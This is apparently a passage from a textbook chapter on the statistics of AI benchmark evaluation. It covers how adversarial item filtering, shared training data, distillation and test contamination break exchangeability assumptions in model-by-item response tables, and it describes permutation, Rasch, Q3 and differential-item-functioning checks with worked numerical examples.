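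Kelly and colleagues' main comparison includes 18 models, 16 of which came out after the data collection. The filter therefore did not directly penalize those 16, although some are successors of models used to filter the prompts. They report scores for several of the filtering models, but only beside later or otherwise different systems, so the effect of the filter cannot be separated from real differences in ability. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the prompts are not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

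Li proves that a model's own vote cannot help it if the benchmark scores the same answers that decided which items to keep. Suppose four models vote, and an item is kept if at most one of them solves it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the item. The item is then kept if A fails and dropped if A solves it, so A's vote can add only failures to its record.

For example, suppose 100 items stay regardless of A's answers, and A solves 20 of them. Another 30 stay only if A fails them, and it fails 18. A's score is then 20/118, or 17%. If an outside model replaces A on the panel and fails 20 of those 30 items, including 10 that A solves, A's score becomes 30/120, or 25%.

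In archived results from BigCodeBench, Li found that the penalty for panel members also appeared when they answered in a different prompt format, so their failures were not all chance. When half the panel came from one model line, other models of that line were also at a modest disadvantage. Li also examined the original MMLU questions that remained in MMLU-Pro after its developers filtered them with a panel of models. Unusual changes in ranking were concentrated among models near chance performance and descendants of Llama 2, which had held half the panel's votes. Li did not establish any reversal in rank between the panel models and models unrelated to them.

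Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how strict the filter is and which models it uses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language datasets against each of 18 models. Nearly all models fell several places in the ranking when the filter shared their pretrained base model, and none rose. By contrast, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) removed only questions that all six models in a pool could answer, then tested a seventh. Middle-ranking models scored within three points of the pool's average, and the held-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set.

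A filter may also fail to make items hard for a stronger model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice items that a model can answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the remaining items with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items.

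Filters can also favour the models they use. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Since refusal is the safe response, this could raise those families' scores. The paper compares 15 models from these families with three general-purpose models from other families. Two of the five families stood out, but they also have a reputation for strong safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the filter contributed.

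Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of submitted questions have a wrong key and all of them are kept, along with 10% of the rest, then 17% of the kept questions have a wrong key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. On such questions, a zero in a model's row is not evidence that the model lacks ability.

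## What does shared training data do to the assumption?

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may make the same mistakes. A model may also have learned from the test itself, which researchers call contamination. Separate exchangeability can still hold in both cases, but the row and column variables of the response matrix then no longer have the meaning an evaluator intends.

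### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to the 14,042 MMLU questions in HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks.

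| Source of answers | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, on the leaderboard, architecture.

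Some of this agreement could arise without shared data. Suppose every model that gets a question wrong picks the same tempting option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. Two models that choose independently will then agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, close to the HELM figure. In the Aldous-Hoover representation, the appeal of each option is part of the item variable V_j.

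*The One-Word Census* (2026) avoids this problem by asking 105 models from more than twenty labs questions with no right answer. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Neither ability nor difficulty can explain this agreement. It may come from shared training text or from similar methods of turning language models into assistants.

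### Models that fail the same items

A response matrix of zeros and ones shows whether models fail the same items, but not which wrong option each model chose. Some correlation between models' results is normal. In the running example, the strong and weak models' results have a correlation of 0.27 across items only because both do worse on hard ones.

Kohli (2026) found a higher correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for model families in the previous section, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈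 2.2.

To test whether difficulty explained this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation fell to 0.06, so human disagreement accounts for little of it. But an item can be hard for language models without dividing people, and that kind of difficulty also belongs to V_j. The result therefore rules out independence given human disagreement, but does not show that local independence given V_j fails. There are signs of a shared bias, though. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and in about half of these joint mistakes they predicted a contradiction, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions.

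Using models from different developers reduces the correlation only slightly. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the average correlation on a mix of benchmarks was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p_1 and p_2, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

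p_1 p_2 + ρ √[p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)].

With both rates at 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 4.2% to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in ρ when they paired models from different families. They used classifiers that infer from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

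Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often every model fails. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A one-factor statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and using every pairwise correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with just 17 such problems, but its 95% interval starts at 3.0%, above both predictions. The response function φ may therefore be close to zero for every model on a small group of items. A gap in every model's training data, an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key would each produce this.

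Models can share errors even without test leakage. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data. Part of this correlation would arise for any forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes them all wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

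*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes models' shared errors to their training text. Models from four families answered questions about 300 writing systems, and their errors leaned in nearly the same directions even after a correction for how common each feature is. The paper argues that the families share little except training text from the same web. Testing this properly would require a model trained on different text.

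### Difficulty or an extra dimension

To see where shared data enters the theorem, suppose there are two collections of training text, each used by half the models and each covering a different half of the items. A model solves an item with probability 0.9 if the collection it was trained on covers that item, and 0.5 otherwise. On average, every model then solves 70% of the items, and every item is solved by 70% of the models.

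A Rasch model would give all the AI models the same ability and all the items the same difficulty. It would predict that any two models both solve an item with probability 0.49. The true probability is ½ (0.81 + 0.25) = 0.53 if they learned from the same collection, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if they did not. So local independence fails in the one-ability model. It holds again once we add a second dimension:

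log-odds of success = 1.10 + 1.10 z_i w_j,

where z_i is +1 or −1 depending on the model's collection, and w_j is +1 or −1 depending on the item's. If the analyst does not know who used which collection, z_i is part of U_i and w_j is part of V_j, and the table is separately exchangeable.

Now suppose the table contains only models trained on the first collection. Their success rate is 90% on items in that collection and 50% on the rest. A Rasch model fits perfectly by assigning a lower difficulty to the items in the collection, and no unexplained correlation remains. The effect of training data that all the models share therefore looks like item difficulty.

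Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found both effects in real tables. They analysed 72 models on the HELM questions and 451 on MMLU-Pro. When they fitted an IRT model in which all items were equally difficult, many pairs of AI models had strongly correlated residuals (the differences between actual and predicted results). When they let difficulty vary, these correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Adding more ability dimensions brought the correlations closer to zero.

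Jo and colleagues prove that any joint distribution of m models' results on an item is a mixture of distributions in which the results are independent. In the simplest construction, the hidden variable is the full list of the models' results on the item, so each model's success probability is 0 or 1. Local independence therefore always holds given a rich enough hidden variable, and finding it is no evidence that the models learned separately.

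Their second experiment varied which models were in the table. With only OpenAI's models, the residual correlations were close to noise. The same models' residuals appeared correlated once the table included other developers' models, because the estimated difficulties no longer described what was hard for OpenAI's models in particular. Residual correlations from a table of closely related models are therefore a poor test for the effects of shared data.

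Extra dimensions also need interpretation. In a two-dimensional fit to the MMLU-Pro results, the models formed two clusters. Jo and colleagues found that these clusters matched the models' origins, such as common contributors and model families, better than they matched strengths in different subjects. Labelling the two dimensions "mathematics" and "reading" would therefore have been a mistake.

### Learning from a common teacher

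Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often make small reasoning models by fine-tuning them on a stronger model's solutions. Two models distilled from the same model can share errors even if their original training data did not overlap.

Suppose a teacher solves 70% of items. On each item, a student copies the teacher's result with probability ½ and otherwise answers independently, with a 70% chance of success. The student solves 85% of the items that the teacher solves and 35% of the rest, which is 70% overall. The student's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's and 0.5², or 0.25, with those of another student of the same teacher. Students of unrelated teachers would have a correlation of 0 here.

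If the analyst does not know which model taught which, a student's teacher is part of U_i, and each teacher's result on the item is part of V_j. If the analyst knows that row 1 is the teacher and rows 2 and 3 are its students, the three cannot be treated as exchangeable, because the correlation between rows 1 and 2 differs from the one between rows 2 and 3. If every row is a student of the same teacher, and that teacher is not in the data, the items it got wrong look hard. The estimated difficulties would then be misleading for predicting the results of a model with another teacher.

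Outsiders often can't tell whether distillation took place. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that directly links these models. Two Llama models, one a text model and the other a vision model based on a related text model, agreed on 97% of such questions. Agreement this close suggests a common source, but that source could be a teacher or a base model.

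### When the test is in the training data

A model can only have seen a test item in training if somebody published or leaked the item before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Let c_i be the cutoff of model i and d_j the publication date of item j. For a simple example, suppose each model has seen exactly the items published before its cutoff. Suppose also that all models are equally able, and solve unseen items with probability 0.5 and seen ones with probability 0.9.

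As before, dates that the analyst does not know are part of U_i and V_j. These two variables determine whether model i has seen item j, and φ(U_i, V_j) is 0.9 if d_j is earlier than c_i and 0.5 otherwise. The table is separately exchangeable if cutoffs and dates are drawn independently. But if both are spread evenly over the same three years, a model whose cutoff falls a fraction t of the way through that period has seen a fraction t of the items. It solves a fraction 0.5 + 0.4t of all items. Ranking these models by accuracy therefore ranks them by cutoff, although their abilities are identical.

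Once the analyst knows the dates, the symmetry fails. These are the success probabilities for two models and two items:

| | Item from 2023 | Item from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a 2024 cutoff | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model with a 2026 cutoff | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The older model solves only the 2023 item with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and only the 2025 item with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. These probabilities would be equal if the columns were exchangeable. The analyst can still reorder models with the same cutoff, or items that the same models have seen.

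Real exposure is less uniform, because developers filter their data and miss some pages. If a page is absent from everyone's data, its absence is part of V_j. If one developer's filter happened to remove one item, that removal is part of W_ij, the variable for a single cell.

### How exposure becomes ability

Suppose models A and B are equally able and both solve 50% of unseen items. A has seen none of the test, while B has seen half of it and solves 90% of that half. B then scores ½ (90% + 50%) = 70%, and A scores 50%.

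If we fit a Rasch model in which every item has difficulty 0, A's ability is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and B's is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The fit predicts that B will solve 70% of new items of the same difficulty, but B will solve only 50%. The standard error of the 20-point gap between A and B falls from 6.8 points with 100 items to 0.7 points with 10,000, so with more items the false conclusion that B is more able than A looks almost certain.

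B's results from a single run may look normal. If chance determined which items B saw, its row has the same distribution as that of a clean model that solves every item with probability 0.7. The 70% is correct as B's generalized accuracy for a population of items half of which B has seen, but evaluators usually care about a different population, new problems.

Comparing a model with others helps only if they have seen different items. Suppose nine out of ten models have seen the same half of the test. The success rate is 86% on the seen items and 50% on the others, so an IRT fit treats the seen items as easier. The one model that has not seen them appears less able than the other nine. A more flexible statistical model, such as the Rasch model with the map that Luo and colleagues added, could place AI models close to the items they have seen, but we could not tell from the fit whether the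 closeness came from memory or from skill.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, describes contamination as a second causal path to a correct answer, through memory instead of the target ability. The chapter represents any such unwanted influence with the formula

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij,

where Y_ij is the response, θ_i is the ability, N_i is the unwanted influence, λ_j and γ_j measure how strongly each affects item j, and z_ij is specific to the cell. If the analyst observes N_i, they can control for it. If N_i is hidden, a single benchmark cannot separate it from θ_i. In the same way, knowing the dates destroys the symmetry but makes it possible to correct the scores.

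### Effects on scores and rankings

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the worked example. They fine-tuned two small language models on reasoning problems, then repeated the training after adding a random half of the questions from six benchmarks. A stronger model wrote the solutions.

| Average score on six benchmarks | Clean training | Half the questions added |
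|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 40.7% |

Qwen leads Llama by five points when both have clean training. If Llama has seen half the questions in training and Qwen has seen none, Llama leads by two. After a contaminated and a clean version of Qwen both had a further round of reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated version was five points ahead, and its contamination was harder to detect than before.

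Contamination can also make a benchmark seem to measure something new. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated a leak by raising the scores of a random 30% of models on one MMLU subject by a fifth of the score range. This made scores on that subject harder to predict from scores on the others. One method for choosing an informative subset of subjects favors those that are hard to predict, and under this method the leaked subject rose from 57th place to a median of 10th.

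### The published-order test

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used exchangeability to test for contamination. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a whole benchmark file. If the items in the file are exchangeable and the model was not trained on it, the published order should be no more probable on average than a shuffled one. A model that has memorised the file will tend to assign the published order a higher probability.

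The simplest version compares the published order with many random shuffles. Without contamination, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so if the model gives it a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. Very small p-values would need very many shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a version that needs less computation. It cuts the file into consecutive pieces, for example 50, and shuffles the items within each piece. For each piece, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across pieces is above zero.

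To see how well this works, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten test sets, which they had shuffled to guarantee exchangeability. The version that needs less compute detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

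They then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The clearest sign of contamination was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the p-value of 0.001 was borderline given the number of tests.

The exchangeability here concerns the text of the questions in a file, not the results in a response matrix. Benchmark files often lack it, for example because their questions are numbered or related questions are kept together. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files lack it, because the test gave positive results on them for models that could not have seen MMLU. They recommend that developers shuffle a benchmark before publishing it and state that they did.

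The test also requires access to the model's probabilities and detects only copies in the published order. It would miss a model that learned the answers from paraphrased or reshuffled questions. If a model does assign a higher probability to the published order, that does not show that its score rose.

### Audits since then

Later uses of the test show how much its results depend on the controls. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every open model tested except the base version of Gemma. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied it to 14 models and four benchmarks with a significance threshold of 0.05, and flagged OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA. Across 56 model-benchmark pairs, we would expect about three flags by chance alone.

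*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) added control models with no documented training on medical questions. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the test flagged the general model LLaVA-OneVision (p = 0.002), but it also flagged BLIP-2, one of the controls (p = 0.0016). Xu and colleagues concluded that the cause was the file's order, which groups questions by source slide. A second control, InstructBLIP, showed no effect on the same file, so one clean control is not enough to rule out this kind of error.

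Two other findings held up against the controls. The test flagged Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, another medical benchmark, but did not flag either control. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, it flagged all five medical and general models tested but did not flag BLIP-2.

The same study shows the danger of inferring shared training data from shared successes. On SLAKE-En, two models had the same list of 25 suspiciously easy questions. The researchers first took this as a sign of shared training data, then withdrew the claim when BLIP-2 produced much the same pattern. They also found that about a fifth of SLAKE-En's images closely resembled images in a large public collection of medical figures. But nearly all the matches they checked showed different patients, and models were not consistently more likely to answer questions about the matched images correctly.

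A negative result may simply mean that an audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat the audited items as a mixture in which a share q has been seen. An audit computes some score for each item, such as whether the answer is correct. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, an audit needs roughly

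m = [2.486/(q e)]²

items. For model B in the worked example, q is 0.5 and e is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, so about 39 items are enough. If B had seen only 5% of the test, the audit would need almost 3,900. Both figures assume that the auditor already knows how often B solves comparable unseen items, which is usually the hard part. Shihab and colleagues also found the formula unreliable when it prescribed small samples, and recommend simulating the planned audit instead. They cite a study by Zarzecki and colleagues of 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

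*Excess Separability* (2026) uses exchangeability differently. It trains a classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish two sets of items, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier that uses only superficial features. Without contamination, the set labels are exchangeable, so shuffling them shows how large a difference in accuracy could arise by chance.

*DyePack* requires the benchmark's developer to add marked items with randomly chosen target answers before release, so it cannot help with benchmarks that are already public. A model that has never trained on the file can match the targets only by luck, so the developer can calculate the exact rate of false accusations without access to the model's probabilities. The random choice supplies the symmetry, so the developer does not have to assume that the real questions are exchangeable.

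## How can the assumption be checked?

A response matrix without labels cannot refute separate exchangeability. Suppose a benchmark lists its items from easy to hard, and someone shuffles the rows and columns at random. Every ordering of the rows and columns is then equally likely, so the shuffled table is finitely exchangeable, whatever process produced the results.

To check the symmetry, an evaluator needs a label that existed before any shuffling, such as an item's position in the file, its date or subject, or a model's family. The evaluator can then test whether the results depend on that label. Efron (2009), in *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?*, looked for drift in gene-expression measurements and warned that such tests are impossible "if the initial order is lost". Developers who shuffle a benchmark before publishing it, as Oren and colleagues recommend, should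 therefore record the original order.

### Permuting whole rows or columns

A permutation test of item order has four steps:

1. Choose the label and a statistic before looking at the results.
2. Calculate the statistic for the actual table.
3. Put the whole columns in a random order, calculate the statistic again, and repeat this R times.
4. Count the number b of random orders with a statistic at least as extreme as the actual one. The p-value is (1 + b)/(R + 1).

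Suppose we suspect that the items in this table get harder from left to right.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The statistic T is the sum of each item's position multiplied by its number of successes, so it is low if successes are concentrated on early items. Here it is 4 + 6 + 6 + 8 + 0 = 24. The table is small enough to try all 5! = 120 column orders instead of a random sample. Only the actual order and the one that swaps items 3 and 4 give a T as low as 24, so the p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. This is fairly strong evidence that position matters.

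If the columns are exchangeable, the actual order is no more likely than any other to give an extreme T. *The mosaic permutation test* (2024) proves the general result behind this, which is that exchangeable variables and random permutations of them form an exchangeable sequence. A p-value of 0.05 or less therefore occurs at most 5% of the time under exchangeability, whatever the models' abilities and the items' difficulties. To test a label on the models, such as release date, the evaluator permutes whole rows instead.

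Permuting single cells is a mistake because it tests a different and stronger assumption, that each model's results can be reordered separately from the other models' results. If we shuffle them this way, there are 5 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 2,500 equally likely ways to place the successes, and only five of them give a T of 24 or less, so the p-value falls to 0.002. But the assumption would give a model the same chance of success on every item. Any benchmark with easy and hard items violates that, even if the order of the items means nothing.

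The error from shuffling each model's row separately grows with the number of models. Suppose 20 models all solve items 1 and 2 and all fail items 3 and 4. The two easy items come first in one of the six possible arrangements, so permuting whole columns gives a p-value of 1/6. Shuffling each row separately gives (1/6)^20, or about 3 × 10^−16, because each model contributes another factor of 1/6, even though the extra models add no information about the order of the four items.

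Known groups also restrict the shuffling. If several questions share a passage, the evaluator should move them together when testing whether the order of the passages matters. To test whether an item's date matters beyond its subject, the evaluator should permute dates only within each subject, which checks exchangeability conditional on subject.

The choice of statistic determines which patterns a test can detect. Efron's data covered 20,426 genes in 44 healthy people, with one column per person. He removed the average of every row and column, so that all columns had the same average. He then scored each person using the strongest pattern of correlation between columns, and looked for runs of neighbouring columns with high scores. Only three of 5,000 permutations had a stronger block pattern than the actual order, in which columns 27 to 32 stood out. In a benchmark, a similar statistic could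 show that different models do better on later items than on earlier ones, even if the average success rate is constant throughout the file.

Testing many labels creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 64% even if no label matters. A label whose test is not significant may still matter in a way the chosen statistic does not measure.

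### Covariances and split halves

Infinite exchangeability rules out a negative covariance between two results in the same row, but this is hard to check from one run of one model. If we subtract the row's average, the products of deviations for different items always average to zero or less, however the results were produced. To check the covariance, the evaluator needs repeated runs, several models or groups of items.

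In their MMLU study, Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions into two random groups of equal size and correlated the subjects' accuracies on the two halves. The positive correlations support the assumption that subjects differ in a stable way. They are slightly too low, because an unusually high score on one half of a fixed set of questions implies a lower score on the other. But random halves mix early and late questions, so comparing them cannot reveal a trend. In the earlier example of 100 items whose success rate falls steadily from 90% to 10%, two random halves both average about 50%, while the first 50 items average 70% and the last 50 average 30%.

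Negative correlations between labelled groups of items are evidence against a single ability that helps on every item. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) correlated models' scores on the subtasks of BBH. The average correlation was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the scores predicted from each model's size, and the correlations between some pairs of subtasks became slightly negative.

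*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found much stronger negative correlations, between −0.77 and −0.67. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in ability across eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. These results don't contradict exchangeability for an analyst who does not know which items reward refusal.

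### Correlations left over after an IRT fit

Yen's Q3 tests local independence by measuring the correlation that remains between two items after accounting for the fitted abilities. A high Q3 may just mean that the fitted model has too few dimensions.

A fixed threshold for Q3 is misleading because the size of chance correlations depends on the number of models. With 65 independent models, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.12, so roughly one pair in nine would lie outside ±0.20 by chance, whereas almost none would with 1,000 models.

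*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies grading criteria instead of test questions, sets the threshold by simulation. It generates data that satisfy local independence, runs the whole analysis on them, including the refitting, and takes the 95th percentile of |Q3|. This threshold flags 5% of pairs when the criteria are locally independent. The refitting matters because errors in the estimated traits leave some correlation between results even when local independence holds.

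The same calculation works for pairs of models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) applies it, along with other measures, to 18 models from six families. For each model and task, it subtracts the predicted probability of failure at the task's difficulty from the actual result, then correlates the residuals between models.

Efron proves that once the row and column averages have been subtracted from an m × n table X, the mean squared covariance over all pairs of columns, tr[(XᵀX)²]/(mn)², equals the mean squared covariance over all pairs of rows, tr[(XXᵀ)²]/(mn)². The overall size of the remaining correlations between items therefore cannot show whether the items share templates or the models share a base model. Separating these explanations requires labels.

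Related models also make each correlation less accurate. For normally distributed data, Efron shows that m correlated rows estimate the correlation between two columns only as well as

m/[1 + (m − 1)r²]

independent rows, where r is the root-mean-square correlation between rows. His 20,426 genes were worth about 17 independent ones. By this formula, 100 models whose leftover results have an r of 0.3 are worth about ten. A simulation with independent models would then set the threshold for Q3 too low.

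### Sampling tables with the same totals

Under a Rasch model, every table with the same row and column totals is equally likely. According to *Connecting tables with zero-one entries by a subset of a Markov basis* (2009), Rasch proposed an exact test based on this fact. The evaluator compares the actual table with random tables that have the same totals, so the test needs neither estimates of ability nor a large sample.

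Suppose six models attempt six items. Models 1 to 3 solve only items 1 to 3, and models 4 to 6 solve only items 4 to 6, so every row and column of the results table sums to 3. There are 297,200 tables of zeros and ones with these totals. In 200 of them, the models divide into two groups of three that solve opposite halves of the test. Under a Rasch model, all tables with the same totals are equally likely, so such a division has a probability of 0.07% given the totals.

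Permuting whole rows and columns would not detect this pattern, because every reordering of the table has the same kind of division. So the table is strong evidence against the Rasch model but no evidence against exchangeability. Conversely, items that get steadily harder can fit a Rasch model perfectly while violating exchangeability.

Listing all the tables is impossible for a real benchmark. In 1989, the statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed a random walk through these tables, and Ivo Ponocny later developed the method into a set of tests for the Rasch model. Each step picks two rows and two columns at random and makes a switch of the kind in Lauritzen's proof if the four cells where they meet allow it. Such switches can reach every table with the same totals, and in the long run the walk visits them all equally often.

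The walk can be slow because most attempted switches are impossible and a successful one changes only four cells. In *The Snake Algorithm*, Nie, Wang and Zhang (2026) calculate that a 100 × 100 table with a single 1 in each row and column needs about 1.15 million steps to become properly mixed, and a 1,000 × 1,000 table of the same kind needs more than 1.7 billion.

Their alternative starts at a random cell. It moves from a 1 to a random 0 in the same row, and from a 0 to a random 1 in the same column, until the path closes into a loop. It then flips every cell in the loop. Each row and column involved loses a 1 and gains a 1, so the row and column totals stay the same. Every step succeeds, and in sparse tables the number of flipped cells grows roughly with the square root of the table's size.

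*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) uses such a walk to test whether one Rasch model fits both men and women. Its statistic measures how much the fit improves when each gender has its own item difficulties, and the p-value was 0.03. An evaluator could run the same test on AI models, grouping them by model family instead of gender.

A Rasch model also requires all items to have the same slope. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this by comparing the Rasch model's fit with that of a 2PL model, and rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks. Estimated slopes within each benchmark varied by about a factor of ten.

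### Items that favour one group of models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if its difficulty or slope differs between groups of equal ability, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains. For example, if an item's difficulty is 0 for one model family and 1 for another, models with an ability of 0 solve it 50% of the time in the first family and 27% in the second. *Position* (2025) formally defines the absence of DIF as measurement invariance, which means that the group provides no further information about the result once we know the trait.

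DIF is a narrower failure than a loss of exchangeability between models. If two model families differ only in ability, an analyst who knows the families can't treat their rows as exchangeable, but there is no DIF. With DIF, a model's family still helps predict its response to an item after the analyst has allowed for ability.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether DIF between five LLM families affects rankings. For each benchmark, they first fitted a model with between 8 and 128 dimensions, without using the family labels, and estimated how far each family departed from this fit on each item. To avoid choosing items and judging rankings with the same data, they divided the LLMs into two halves with no publisher in common. They used one half to find the 50% of items with the least DIF and ranked the LLMs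 in the other half on those items. They then repeated this with the halves swapped.

The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full set of items differ by at most one percentage point. It shows how often the low-DIF items reverse the order of the two models, and how often random sets of items with the same length, subject mix and difficulty mix do.

| Benchmark | Reversed by low-DIF items | Reversed by random items (median) |
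|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, none of 1,000 random sets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items, so each p-value is 1/1,001. But part of the effect does not come from differences between families, because near-tied models of the same family also changed places about ten percentage points more often with the low-DIF items than with random items. The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.90, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

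The low-DIF ranking may be wrong. An item may favour a family because of a quirk in its format, or because that family is better at the skill the item tests. Zheng and Yang say a large family effect does not establish that an item is unfair.

### The same questions in other languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied the idea of DIF to translated benchmarks. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. The groups are language versions of the items, and the same models answer every version.

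A benchmark may be harder in Swahili than in English just because models know less Swahili. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues aligned the scales using anchor items, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item had become easier or harder relative to the anchors.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items whose difficulty shifted significantly | 48.3% | 31.8% |
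| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Mean shift in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

For a model with a 50% chance of solving the item, the average shift changes the probability of success by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of shifted items on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. So an analyst who knows which language an item is in cannot treat a translation as interchangeable with the original, even after correcting for the language's overall difficulty.

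The share of shifted items is probably too high. The standard errors treat the models as independent, but they come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries share a base model. Dhar and colleagues also chose the anchors for their stability in the same data, which may make the other items look less stable by comparison.

Slopes transferred between languages less well than difficulties. On MGSM, agreement between languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for the ranking of items by difficulty and 0.19 for the ranking by slope. This affects shortened tests. Dhar and colleagues used one language to select half of the Global MMLU items, then ranked held-out models in another language. The median correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 when they selected items with a Rasch model and 0.73 with a model that also had slopes and guessing rates. Selecting items by their average success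 rate worked as well as the Rasch model.

### Items that stronger models get wrong

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a failure of monotonicity to find wrong answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items ask factual questions and others ask which of several responses is best. Their response function has a floor c and a ceiling h:

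φ = c + (h − c) σ(s(θ − d)),

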